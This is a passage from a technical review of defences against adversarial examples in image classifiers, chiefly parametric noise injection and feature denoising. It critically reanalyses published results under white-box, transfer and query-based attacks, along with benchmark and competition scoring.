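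Whether the fixed-draw figure is the right one depends on what the attacker knows. Fixing the draw gives the attacker access to the random numbers, which a white-box attacker does not have under the usual definition.

The difference can be large. For example, a defence might pick at random between two networks that are each easy to fool, but that no single perturbation fools together. If the choice is fixed before the attack, accuracy under attack is 0%. If the attacker has to choose a perturbation first, the attack fails half the time, even if it averages over many draws. This 50% accuracy protects against a single attempt, but not against an attacker who learns the choice or can keep trying.

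Liu and Wei also predict that, even without revealing the draw, an attack that matches the damaging direction more closely, perhaps through EOT with many more draws, would reduce accuracy further. If so, their 59.3% could be too high even under the usual definition. For random self-ensemble, however, the diminishing returns Dziedzic and Krishnan found suggest a limit to what more draws can achieve.

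With PNI, ResNet-50 scored 44.5% under EOT, which is already below the plain network's 50.9%. If EOT underestimated what an attacker could do, a better attack could only lower PNI's score further. The plain network has no randomness, so this problem can't have inflated its score.

The gap between EOT and a fixed noise draw may be smaller for PNI than for diffusion models. In the diffusion purification system, changing the random numbers affected the output about 170 times as much as changing the image within a small neighbourhood. PNI adds little noise in most layers, at least in the ResNet-20 whose coefficients its designers published, so the damaging directions are probably more similar across draws.

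An easy fixed-draw test of PNI would be to draw the weight noise once, keep it fixed, and attack the resulting network with ordinary PGD. This would show whether the weights are robust under the conditions they were trained for, which the designers' test without noise left uncertain.

### Feature denoising and stronger attacks

Feature-denoising blocks are not random, so averaging makes no difference to them. The doubts about Xie and colleagues' results concern the choice of attack. Their network's lead of just over three points over the same ResNet-152 without the blocks was measured only under attacks with random target classes. That lead is hard to interpret because the untargeted attack in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* left the denoising network with less than 8% accuracy.

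Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced a more demanding test, AutoAttack, in 2020. It combines several white-box and black-box attacks, and, as *CIFS* (2021) explains, an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. A component that hinders only one kind of attack therefore does little to improve measured robustness.

Later researchers have used AutoAttack on other components that modify feature maps. Channel-wise activation suppression (CAS), proposed by Bai and colleagues, and CIFS both weaken channels that seem to help the attacker. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, argue that such channels still contain useful information. Their method, FSR, separates out the suspect features and adjusts them instead of discarding them.

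Gonçalves and colleagues compared these methods on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, using CIFAR-10 and perturbations of up to 8/255. Their own method, A3, rescales channels by learned amounts.

| Component added | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Gain under PGD-20 | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 49.1% | 44.3% | – | – |
| CAS | 82.5% | 50.0% | 43.4% | +0.9 | −0.9 |
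| CIFS | 80.6% | 51.3% | 43.7% | +2.2 | −0.6 |
| FSR | 82.8% | 51.5% | 45.9% | +2.3 | +1.6 |
| A3 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 47.3% | +9.5 | +3.0 |

AutoAttack reduced the gain from each of these components. A3 lost about two thirds of its apparent advantage, and CAS and CIFS did slightly worse than no component. FSR and A3 kept some of their gain, but a lead of two or three points under PGD alone isn't strong evidence that a component improves robustness.

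The results also depend on who trains the networks. *CIFS* reports that its method beat both CAS and the plain ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, whereas Gonçalves and colleagues found the plain network more robust than CIFS. The figures in *CIFS* come from the last pass through the training data, when adversarially trained networks have often begun to overfit, so a component that only slows overfitting can look better. On a wider network, *CIFS* found that the plain version was more robust when each network was tested at its best point in training.

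Gonçalves and colleagues describe feature denoising as an early component of this kind but leave it out of their main CIFAR comparison, so their results do not directly measure how much of its three-point lead would remain under AutoAttack. Encouragingly, feature denoising also raised clean accuracy, whereas all four components in the comparison above lowered it.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

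RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. As of April 2026, no entry in its CIFAR-10 ranking for attacks that change each pixel by at most 8/255 is named after PNI or feature denoising, nor is any of the top three entries for CIFAR-100.

PNI's absence from RobustBench isn't evidence against it, because the benchmark's entry rules call for defences without randomness. The organisers set this rule because random defences often make gradient attacks harder without substantially improving robustness. Feature denoising is deterministic, so the rule wouldn't exclude it, but its main results are for ImageNet at twice the perturbation budget.

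The best CIFAR-10 entry, a very large WideResNet-94-16 trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images, has a robust accuracy of 73.7%. A network from Mądry and colleagues' original work scores 44.0%, slightly below the 45.8% they measured under PGD-20. Adversarial training has thus held up well under stronger attacks, and the leading entries have improved on it largely with bigger networks and more data.

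The second entry, MeanSparse, is closer to feature denoising. After adversarial training, it removes small variations around each channel's average in the network's feature maps. Adding it to the leading network raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.3%, an apparent gain of 1.6 points. But an attack that replaced the MeanSparse operation with a smoother approximation when computing gradients reduced accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below the same network's score without MeanSparse. MeanSparse's two other high-ranking entries, one on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100, show the same reversal.

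## Transferred attacks and the 2018 competition

A transfer attack builds its adversarial examples on a substitute network, so misleading gradients in the target can't hinder it. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain that gradient obfuscation barely moves a network's decision boundaries, so examples found on another network still work.

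When a transfer attack fails, the target may be robust, or the substitute may make different mistakes from the target. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of adversarial examples that transfer at between a few percent and almost 100%, depending on the networks and the data. Attackers can make transfer more likely by building each example against several substitutes at once.

Adversarially trained networks are especially hard to attack by transfer. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists black-box attacks that fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on up to 99.95% of images but a robust ResNet-50 on less than 4%. Networks with PNI or denoising blocks were also adversarially trained, so they should resist most transfer attacks whether or not the added component helps.

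### Transfers between two ResNet-18 networks

Rakin and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training alone and another with both adversarial training and PNI. They ran PGD on each network and tested the resulting images on the other.

| Noise in the PNI network | Accuracy of the PNI network on examples from the plain one | Accuracy of the plain network on examples from the PNI one |
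|---|---|---|
| Weights | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Activations | 74.7% | 75.9% |
| Both | 75.1% | 74.9% |

They concluded from the nearly equal figures that PNI does not reduce the strength of an attack. If the noise had made the gradients less useful to the attacker, examples generated using the PNI network should have been weaker, and the plain network should have classified more of them correctly.

But the two directions differ in both the substitute and the target. As a rough model, suppose the target's accuracy is its resistance $r$ minus the strength $s$ of examples built on the substitute. Equal accuracies then mean

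$$r_{\text{PNI}} - s_{\text{plain}} = r_{\text{plain}} - s_{\text{PNI}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r_{\text{PNI}} - r_{\text{plain}} = s_{\text{plain}} - s_{\text{PNI}}$$

If an attack's success is its strength minus the target's resistance, equal figures mean that any resistance PNI adds is matched by an equal loss in attack strength. The PNI network could then be harder to fool than the plain one only if the noise also weakened the attack. Real networks needn't follow this simple subtraction, but equal figures are poor support for the claim that PNI adds robustness without weakening the attack.

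Rakin and colleagues do not report two useful comparisons that a second plain network would have allowed. Attacking the first plain network with examples from the second and from the PNI network would show how noise affects the attack. Attacking the second plain network and the PNI network with examples from the first would show whether PNI makes the target more resistant.

Transfer may also be a poor measure of how noise affects a white-box attack. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, randomly resized and padded the image at every step of a targeted attack built on several networks. With ten steps, this cut the attack's success on one of those networks from 87.4% to 17.9%. With 1,000 steps, it raised success on a network not used to build the attack from 0.5% to 71.5%. Randomness can therefore hinder an attack on the network it was built for while helping it transfer. They randomised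 the image rather than the weights, but PNI's noise might have a similar effect.

The test rules out only severe obfuscation. Transferred examples left about 75% accuracy, while white-box PGD left PNI's other CIFAR-10 networks with 43.5% to 49.1%. The transfer attack would have beaten white-box PGD only if noisy gradients had hidden roughly 25 points of damage. Popovic and colleagues found a drop of about 16 points on a different network when they averaged PNI's gradients, which would have been too small for this test to detect.

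Qin and Vucinic (2018), in *Noisy Computations during Inference*, ran a cleaner test of how noise affects accuracy on transferred examples. They adversarially trained two CIFAR-10 networks without noise, built adversarial examples on one, and added noise to the other only when it classified them. The attack never used a noisy network, so the noise could not affect its gradients. A noise level of 10% of each signal raised accuracy from 66.5% to 67.7%. The gain was gone at 30%, and accuracy fell to 63.4% at 40%. On MNIST, the best noise level raised accuracy from 97.4% to 97.9%.

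Adding noise to the target model can therefore disrupt some transferred examples, but the benefit here was only about one point. PNI trains its network with the noise, which could increase the benefit.

### The 2017 competition and its scoring

Feature denoising had a much larger black-box test, which grew out of a competition Google Brain organised at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. Teams submitted programs that attacked or defended ImageNet classifiers, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences, and used 5,000 secret images. Perturbation limits varied from 4/255 to 16/255. Attackers couldn't query the defences, so they had to guess which networks the defenders would use.

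The organisers ranked defences by their average accuracy over all attacks. Liao and colleagues won with 95.3%, using four public classifiers, each with its own image denoiser. However, their entry scored only 11.8% against the attack that was most effective on it. The highest worst-case score was 53.6%, from an entry that ranked 24th.

The 2018 competition used a stricter "all-or-nothing" criterion: an image counts as correct only if the defence classifies it correctly under every attack. Let $c_{a,k}$ be 1 if the defence is right about image $k$ under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ images and a set $A$ of attacks, the three scores are:

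$$\text{Average} = \frac{1}{|A|N}\sum_{a,k} c_{a,k}, \qquad \text{Worst attack} = \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_k c_{a,k}, \qquad \text{All-or-nothing} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \min_a c_{a,k}$$

Suppose ten attacks each fool a defence on a different tenth of the images. The average score and the worst-attack score are both 90%, but the all-or-nothing score is 0%, because each image has one attack that succeeds on it. The all-or-nothing score can never exceed the worst-attack score.

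Xie and colleagues ran the five best attacks from 2017 against Liao and colleagues' winning defence, using the new criterion and the new competition's budget of 32/255. The defence's accuracy was 0.04%, and it rose to 13.4% when they excluded the two most damaging attacks.

All five attacks dated from the same year as the defence, so overturning the ranking required no advance in attack methods. Some of the fall is explained by the doubled perturbation budget, since Liao and colleagues had trained their denoisers on attacks at 16/255. But in the original competition, the entry's worst-case score was already 11.8%, so its all-or-nothing score could be no higher than that.

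One of the two most damaging attacks came from the company Preferred Networks. It used a neural network trained in advance to turn any image into an adversarial one, often by adding patterns that classifiers classified as a jigsaw puzzle. Sharma and colleagues took such a network, trained for a budget of 16/255, and doubled the changes it made to each image. This attack fooled the 2017 winner on 100% of 1,000 images.

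### Denoising blocks against the 2017 attacks

Xie and colleagues then ran the same five attacks on their own adversarially trained networks, with a budget of 32/255, twice what they had used in training.

| Network | All-or-nothing accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-152 without added blocks | 43.1% |
| With four null blocks | 44.1% |
| With four local filters (mean, median or bilateral) | 43.6% to 44.4% |
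| With four non-local blocks, dot product | 46.2% |
| With four non-local blocks, Gaussian | 46.4% |
| With 50 non-local blocks, Gaussian | 49.5% |

The network had most of its robustness before the blocks were added. The four Gaussian blocks added 3.3 points, of which null blocks, which contain no filter, added 1.0. The dot-product version gained 2.1 points over the null version, which is the fairest comparison for the filter itself because the two have the same number of parameters.

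The local filters did no better than the null blocks, although every kind of filter had beaten the null blocks under white-box attack. Xie and colleagues conclude that non-local denoising matters more than local denoising against these attacks. The result would be the same if the non-local blocks helped by using the whole image rather than by removing noise.

The four Gaussian blocks again raised accuracy about as much on clean images as on attacked ones, so the gap between the two accuracies narrowed only from 19.2 to 18.9 points.

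The version with 50 blocks gained another 3.1 points. Its 50 matrices $W$ alone contain about 53 million weights, which nearly doubles the size of ResNet-152. Xie and colleagues didn't report a control network with 50 null blocks, so it's unknown how much of the gain came from the extra filters.

These results also can't be used to check for gradient obfuscation. That check would require white-box attacks at the same perturbation budget, but Xie and colleagues ran theirs at 16/255.

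### The 2018 competition

GeekPwn, a Chinese hacking contest, organised the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) in 2018. Each defence faced 48 attacks on a secret set of images similar to ImageNet. Xie and colleagues' entry won with 50.6%, and the runner-up scored 40.8%. More than 20 teams submitted defences, but none besides the top two reached 10%, and many were below 1%.

The third-placed defence, by Sharma and colleagues, shows how severe the criterion was. It reduced each pixel value to four levels, added random noise, and passed the image to five public adversarially trained networks. If the networks predicted "jigsaw puzzle", the defence switched to the second most likely class. In the team's own tests, it scored 42.0% against their jigsaw attack and 44.2% against the method that won the 2017 attack tracks. Against all 48 attacks at once, it scored below 10%.

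The winning margin of almost ten points is evidence that Xie and colleagues' whole system was robust, since independent teams built the attacks. It doesn't measure the effect of the denoising blocks, because the team did not enter the same ResNeXt-101 without them, and the runner-up's system could have differed from theirs in many ways.

Adversarial training probably accounts for much of the result. Sharma and colleagues called it computationally impractical on ImageNet, and their defence relied on networks that anyone could download. Xie and colleagues had 128 graphics processors, enough to train their own network adversarially. Their ResNet-152 had scored 43.1% against the five attacks from 2017 without denoising blocks, so a version without them might also have ranked high in 2018. But the attacks and images were different, so the 43.1% can't be compared directly with the runner-up's 40.8%.

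The attackers also could not fit their attacks to the winning network. Sharma and colleagues won the targeted track with an attack that used the five public adversarially trained networks, all from the Inception family. Teams had to process 1,000 images in 1,000 seconds, about five times as fast as the year before. Another paper titled *CAAD 2018* (2018) describes the attacks that took second and third place in the untargeted track, which used ten pretrained networks, again without access to Xie and colleagues' entry. A privately trained network therefore faced only transferred attacks, while a defence built on one of these public networks faced something close to a white-box attack.

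Under 100 steps of white-box PGD, the winning network did slightly worse than the plain ResNet-152.

### Later transfer attacks on the released networks

Xie and colleagues released their trained networks, and designers of new attacks have used them as hard targets. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, argue that ordinary attacks transfer badly because they stop at points that work only on the substitute. At each step, their method finds the nearby point where the attack works worst and improves the attack from there. The resulting examples should still work if the target differs a little from the substitute. Qin, Fan and colleagues included feature denoising among the defences they attacked.

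*Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* (2021) cites earlier work showing that transfer techniques are less effective against three of the released networks, and attacks them with white-box methods instead. It calls all three feature-denoising models, but one is labelled "Res152_B", which suggests that it is the baseline ResNet-152 without denoising blocks. If so, the plain network is also known to be hard to attack by transfer, which again points to adversarial training as the main cause of this resistance.

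### Substitutes fitted to the target

An attacker who can query the target can build a better substitute. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) sent training images to each defence, recorded the labels it returned, and trained a substitute to reproduce them. They then ran six standard attacks on the substitute and tested the resulting adversarial images on the defence.

Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. On each dataset, seven of the nine raised accuracy under attack by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network. The best defence on CIFAR-10 combined several classifiers, each with its own secret image transformation, and rejected an image when they disagreed. It raised accuracy under the most effective attack by 66.7 points but lowered accuracy on clean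 images by 17 points. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that rejecting images helps partly because it deprives the attacker of labels for training a substitute model.

Fitting the substitute did not greatly change which defences did best. Substitutes trained on the original labels, without any queries, produced a similar ranking.

The study included neither PNI nor feature denoising. (The "FD" in its tables is feature distillation, a defence based on JPEG compression.) It also deliberately left out adversarial training, because combining it with other defences makes it hard to tell where the security comes from. PNI can't be tested without adversarial training, since its learned noise then shrinks almost to nothing. A fair test would fit one substitute to an adversarially trained network with PNI and another to one without it, and compare how well each network withstands attacks from its own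 substitute.

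## Attacks that query the model

An attacker who can query the target doesn't need a substitute network, because enough of the target's answers can replace the gradients that a white-box attacker would compute. These attacks need many queries, which most of the experiments below limit to between 1,000 and 20,000 per image. PNI has an obvious advantage against them because its fresh noise changes the scores each time the attacker submits the same image.

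### Estimating a gradient from scores

A score-based attacker sees the class scores and usually combines them into a margin: the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. The network misclassifies the image once the margin drops below zero. To find how the margin $L$ responds to one pixel value, the attacker raises the value slightly and queries, lowers it and queries again, and divides the difference by the distance between the two:

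$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x + h\,e_i) - L(x - h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ selects the $i$-th pixel value and $h$ is the step. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, uses these estimated slopes to run the Carlini–Wagner attack without access to the network's internals. Estimating every slope of a CIFAR-10 image once would take 6,144 queries, so the version that Dong and colleagues used changes one randomly chosen pixel value at a time.

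NES (natural evolution strategies) moves all the pixel values at once, along $q$ random directions:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{L(x + h\,u_i) - L(x - h\,u_i)}{2h}\,u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers. For a small step, the fraction is close to $u_i^{\top}\nabla L$, the slope along that direction, so each term is close to $u_i u_i^{\top}\nabla L$. The average of $u_i u_i^{\top}$ over many random directions is close to the identity matrix, so the average of the terms is close to $\nabla L$. The attacker then takes the same kind of steps as in PGD. With 100 directions per step and two queries per direction, a limit of 20,000 queries allows 100 steps.

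NATTACK doesn't estimate a gradient. It learns a Gaussian distribution around the image from which a random sample is likely to fool the network.

### Searching without a gradient

In a random search attack, the attacker proposes a change to the image, queries the network, and keeps the change only if the margin has fallen. In the Square attack, each proposal alters a square patch at a random position in the image. Its designers include Croce and Hein, who also introduced AutoAttack.

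A decision-based attacker sees only labels, and a label says nothing about whether a small change has helped. The usual solution is to start from an image that the network already gets wrong, such as random pixels, and move towards the original while the label stays wrong. The Boundary attack does this with a random walk. Other attacks measure how far the decision boundary lies in a given direction $d$:

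$$g(d) = \min\big\{\,r : \text{the label of } x + r\,d/\|d\| \text{ is wrong}\,\big\}$$

A binary search finds this distance. If the boundary lies between 0 and 8 units away, ten queries locate it to within 0.008. The attacker can then compare directions, or estimate the gradient of $g$ much as NES estimates the gradient of the margin. HopSkipJump, one of the stronger attacks of this kind, alternates between finding the boundary by binary search and estimating which direction to move in.

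### What noise does to the readings

Suppose a change to the image would lower the margin by 0.01, and the network's noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every reading. The attacker compares two readings, so the error in their difference is $0.05\sqrt{2} \approx 0.071$. If the attacker averages $k$ readings of each image,

$$P(\text{right sign}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.01\sqrt{k}}{0.071}\right)$$

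With one query per image, the chance of comparing two images correctly is 56%, barely better than guessing. It rises to 92% with 100 queries per image, but the comparison then takes 200 queries instead of two.

The attacker can often get by with fewer readings by taking a larger step. As long as the network is roughly linear, a step ten times as large changes the margin ten times as much, so the attacker needs only a hundredth of the readings. If the step is too large, though, the difference in margin no longer reflects the slope at the image.

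The ratio between the defender's noise and the attacker's step is central to the theory in Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Their defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\nu$ to every image it receives, and the attacker estimates gradients with steps of size $\mu$. After $Q$ updates, the bound on the average squared gradient is proportional to

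$$\frac{\nu/\mu + \sqrt{2}/2}{\sqrt{Q+1}}$$

The gradient should approach zero as the attack converges, so the number of updates needed to reach a given level grows with the square of the numerator. For noise of 0.02, an attacker with steps of 0.01 needs about 15 times as many updates as without noise, and one with steps of 0.001 needs about 860 times as many. These are upper bounds, so they show how slow an attack might become but don't prove that it must be slow.

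The ratio between the attack's step and the defence's noise also mattered in experiments. When Qin and colleagues defended a CIFAR-10 network with noise of 0.01, NES almost always succeeded once its step was also 0.01.

Noise also hinders attackers who see only labels. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the pixels of images sent to a ResNet-20. The noise changed the label on about 2% of clean images, but on about 25% of the queries from four decision-based attacks. These attacks make most of their queries close to the decision boundary, where a tiny change can flip the label. One flipped label can send a binary search into the wrong half of its range. The defence lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

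### PNI against ZOO

Rakin and colleagues, who designed PNI, tested it against one attack that queries the model, untargeted ZOO, using ResNet-18 networks and 200 random CIFAR-10 test images. The attack succeeded on nearly 80% of images with adversarial training alone, 69.6% with noise on the activations (PNI-A), 57.7% with noise on the weights (PNI-W) and 50.0% with noise on both. They concluded that activation noise alone doesn't necessarily give the robustness claimed for earlier noisy defences.

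With 200 images, each of these rates is uncertain by about plus or minus seven percentage points. The gap between plain adversarial training and PNI-W is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between PNI-W and noise on both could be.

The drop of 22 to 30 points is far larger than any gain PNI showed under white-box attack, which is a reason to suspect that the ZOO attack was weak. ZOO has the same objective as the Carlini–Wagner attack, but when PNI's designers ran that attack with real gradients on ResNet-18, PNI raised the average change needed to fool the network by only about 10%. They also mention no limit on the size of ZOO's changes. Without a limit, an attacker can fool any network by changing the image enough, so a weak search would explain every failure, including the 20% of images that survived on the network without noise.

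Noise hurts ZOO so much because its steps are tiny. Dong and colleagues set the step to 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a fortieth of the difference between one pixel level and the next. If the margin has a slope of 1 with respect to a pixel, the two readings should differ by 0.0002. With noise of 0.05 per reading, the attacker gets the sign of the slope right 50.1% of the time, and would have to average 250,000 readings of each image to reach 92%. The preprint on PNI doesn't give ZOO's step or how much the scores vary, so these figures only illustrate the problem. But a test with larger steps or averaged readings would have been much more demanding.

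The ZOO result also can't support the designers' claim that PNI doesn't rely on gradient obfuscation. They pointed out that black-box attacks did less damage than white-box ones. That comparison is useful when the black-box attack avoids whatever makes the gradients misleading, but ZOO estimates its gradients from the same noisy network.

### White-box and query attacks give different rankings

The benchmark by Dong and colleagues shows how much a ranking of defences can depend on the attacker's access. They ran 15 attacks on eight CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models. The defences tested included feature denoising and random self-ensemble, but not PNI. Random self-ensemble is the defence in the benchmark most similar to PNI, but its noise has a fixed strength and it doesn't use adversarial training.

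On ImageNet, the feature denoising model was the most accurate under untargeted white-box attack. Dong and colleagues took this as evidence that adversarial training with PGD works on ImageNet. They didn't test the same network without denoising blocks, so the result can't show whether the blocks helped.

When the attackers could only query the models, two defences that randomise the input did best in most cases. One was random resizing and padding, Cihang Xie's earlier defence, which Athalye and colleagues had already reduced to 0% accuracy. A defence can therefore do better than others against query attacks even though adversarial examples exist for practically every image.

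The CIFAR-10 results, which allow a closer comparison, are accuracies at 8/255 for random self-ensemble and for an adversarially trained network without noise. BIM is PGD without the random starting point, and SPSA is a close variant of NES.

| Attack | Random self-ensemble | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| White-box BIM, with gradients averaged over the noise | 23.5% | 48.3% |
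| NES | 79.7% | 65.5% |
| SPSA | 78.7% | 61.1% |
| NATTACK | 48.6% | 48.6% |

On the adversarially trained network, NATTACK reduced accuracy to within 0.3 points of the white-box result. On random self-ensemble, it left accuracy 25 points higher than the white-box attack did. The NES results are the most misleading, because random self-ensemble appears 14 points more robust than adversarial training under NES but is 25 points less robust under the white-box attack.

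Dong and colleagues attribute the resistance of randomised defences to unreliable gradient estimates and search directions. This doesn't explain why NATTACK did so much better than NES. The most likely reason is step size, although this is an inference from the settings. NES used steps of 0.001, while random self-ensemble adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the image, 200 times as much. NATTACK drew its samples with a standard deviation of about 0.32 (a variance of 0.1). The budget limits the final change in each pixel value to 0.031, but even that is about 30 times the step NES used. The two attacks differ in other ways too, and the benchmark kept the same settings for every defence. Running NES again with larger steps would show whether step size is the reason.

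### Attackers who average

An attacker who knows that a defence is random can query the same image several times and average the scores. This applies expectation over transformation (EOT) through queries, but leaves fewer queries for the rest of the attack.

Qin and colleagues tested whether attackers can overcome input noise of 0.02 by averaging repeated readings, within a fixed total of 10,000 queries per image. Averaging ten readings of each perturbed image, instead of taking one, cut the Square attack's failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.3% to 17.1% on ImageNet. The failure rate of NES fell only from 48.4% to 44.3% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 76.2% to 78.1% on ImageNet, because it ran out of queries after fewer steps. Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has a limited effect. That fits the NES results, but Square gained far more from averaging than it lost by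 taking fewer steps.

They also point to their theoretical bound, part of which remains however many readings the attacker averages.

Byun and colleagues give a different reason why averaging may not fully undo input noise: the average score of a noisy network can differ from the score of the network without noise. They illustrate this with the function $F(x) = x^{\top}x$. For noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each of $d$ values,

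$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(x+\eta)\big] = x^{\top}x + d\,\sigma^2$$

A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so noise of 0.01 shifts the function's average by about 15. However, this figure comes from evaluating the function only at $x = 0$. The shift is the same for every $x$, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one averaged reading from another. More generally, the attacker wants to fool the noisy network, so it is sensible to attack that network's average score. The difference between this average and the noise-free score matters less than the size of the shift suggests.

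For decision-based attacks, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote. Byun and colleagues tried it with HopSkipJump against input noise of 0.01. With 10,000 queries, using five votes per image lowered the attack's success rate from 22.7% without voting to 18.2%. With 200,000 queries, using 20 votes per image raised it from 31.0% to 46.6%.

### Noise on hidden features

In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) moved the noise from the image to the network's hidden layers, where PNI-A also adds it. They added it to an already trained network and chose its strength by how much clean accuracy they were willing to lose.

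Their analysis treats the network as linear close to the image. In that case, the probability that random search keeps a harmful change or rejects a useful one works out as

$$P(\text{wrong choice}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{R}, \qquad R = \frac{2\nu^2}{\mu^2}\cdot\frac{\|\nabla_h L\|^2}{\|\nabla_x L\|^2}$$

Here $\nu$ is the standard deviation of the noise on the features $h$, and $\mu$ is that of the attacker's changes to the pixels. The second fraction compares the margin's sensitivity to the features with its sensitivity to the pixels. The attacker chooses wrongly 25% of the time when $R$ is 1 and 47% of the time when $R$ is 100, but never more than 50%. A defender can gain by placing noise in a layer where the margin is especially sensitive, but the gain levels off as $R$ grows.

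How much feature noise improves on input noise depends on the network. Nguyen and colleagues ran the Square attack on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 queries, after tuning the two kinds of noise so that they reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount. A VGG-19 kept 58.4% accuracy with feature noise but only 27.1% with input noise. For DeiT, a transformer, the two were nearly equal, at 67.9% and 67.6%.

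Averaging removed much of the noise's benefit. When the attacker averaged ten readings per image, within the same total of 10,000 queries, the VGG-19's accuracy fell to 23.1% with feature noise and 3.2% with input noise. Feature noise was still the better defence, but it had lost well over half of its apparent protection.

Nguyen and colleagues also combined feature noise with adversarial training on ResNet-20, PNI's main test network. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries:

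| Defence | Square | NES | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 32.5% | 67.6% | 31.7% |
| Feature noise | 37.6% | 44.1% | 41.7% |
| Both | 77.8% | 80.6% | 67.0% |

Adding noise to the adversarially trained network raised its accuracy against the Square attack by 45 points. This is close to the comparison needed to evaluate PNI, though the noise strength here was chosen rather than learned, and the noise wasn't used in training. The combined effect may be large because adversarial training makes the margin change slowly as the attacker alters the pixels, so the noise hides each change more easily. But these attackers didn't average the network's outputs over repeated queries, and the VGG-19 results suggest that doing so would remove a good part of the gain.

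### Direct tests of PNI and feature denoising

Qin and colleagues tested both PNI and feature denoising, which Nguyen and colleagues left out of their main experiments. The tests used seven score-based attacks with up to 10,000 queries per image. For each attack, Qin and colleagues chose the step size and the number of readings to average (one, five or ten) that made it most effective, so the attacks were adapted to the noise. Six of the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.05, or about 13/255, while SimBA's limit was on the overall size of the change. NES, ZO-signSGD and Bandit estimate gradients, and the other four search for adversarial examples directly.

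The table gives the percentage of attacks that failed, so higher numbers are better for the defender. "Input noise" is the paper's own defence at a strength of 0.05, added to the adversarially trained network in a nearby row.

| Network | Clean accuracy | NES | ZO-signSGD | Bandit | SignHunter | Square | SimBA | ECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 96.6% | 1.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
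| CIFAR-10, random self-ensemble | 84.1% | 39.6 | 42.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 33.7 | 53.4 |
| CIFAR-10, PNI | 87.2% | 72.5 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 70.8 | 61.2 | 85.7 | 62.3 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 89.5% | 80.7 | 86.2 | 62.3 | 47.6 | 49.9 | 63.5 | 48.4 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training and input noise | 87.4% | 84.2 | 92.3 | 89.1 | 73.7 | 73.0 | 91.2 | 91.1 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 74.9% | 0.0 | 23.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
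| ImageNet, feature denoising | 54.2% | 67.9 | 77.5 | 42.6 | 33.2 | 24.2 | 61.3 | 24.0 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4 | 81.5 | 41.6 | 28.9 | 15.9 | 65.1 | 20.0 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training and input noise | 58.2% | 86.4 | 87.0 | 81.0 | 63.2 | 38.6 | 95.3 | 86.5 |

PNI did better than the adversarially trained network against five of the seven attacks, by 11 to 23 points, and worse against NES and ZO-signSGD. The two networks were trained separately, and Qin and colleagues had chosen the adversarially trained one because it was more robust than others of its kind. PNI's lead against the five attacks is therefore impressive, and PNI held it even though the attackers could average over repeated queries. This is the best evidence that PNI gives some practical protection against query attacks.

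These results don't show that the learned noise strengths matter. Adding plain input noise to the adversarially trained network raised every attack's failure rate by 3.5 to 42.7 points. The resulting network beat PNI in all seven columns, with almost the same clean accuracy. The noise had a single hand-chosen strength and required no new training. Random self-ensemble, which has plenty of noise but no adversarial training, did much worse than both, so neither noise nor adversarial training is enough by itself against these attacks.

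Feature denoising and the adversarially trained ImageNet network performed about equally well. Feature denoising did better in four columns and worse in three, and its average failure rate was 47%, compared with 46% for the other network. Its clean accuracy in this test was 54.2%, well below the 65.3% that its designers measured for ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks, so Qin and colleagues may have used a different version or processed the images differently. The comparison gives no sign that the blocks help against query attacks, but it doesn't isolate their effect. Doing so would require attacking the same ResNet-152 with and without them.

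Byun and colleagues tested PNI on ResNet-20 with four decision-based attacks and 10,000 queries per image. They counted an attack as successful if it fooled the network with a change whose overall size was at most 1.0.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Boundary | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.2% | 89.2% | 76.5% |
| PNI | 85.2% | 15.8% | 18.1% | 20.6% | 20.4% |
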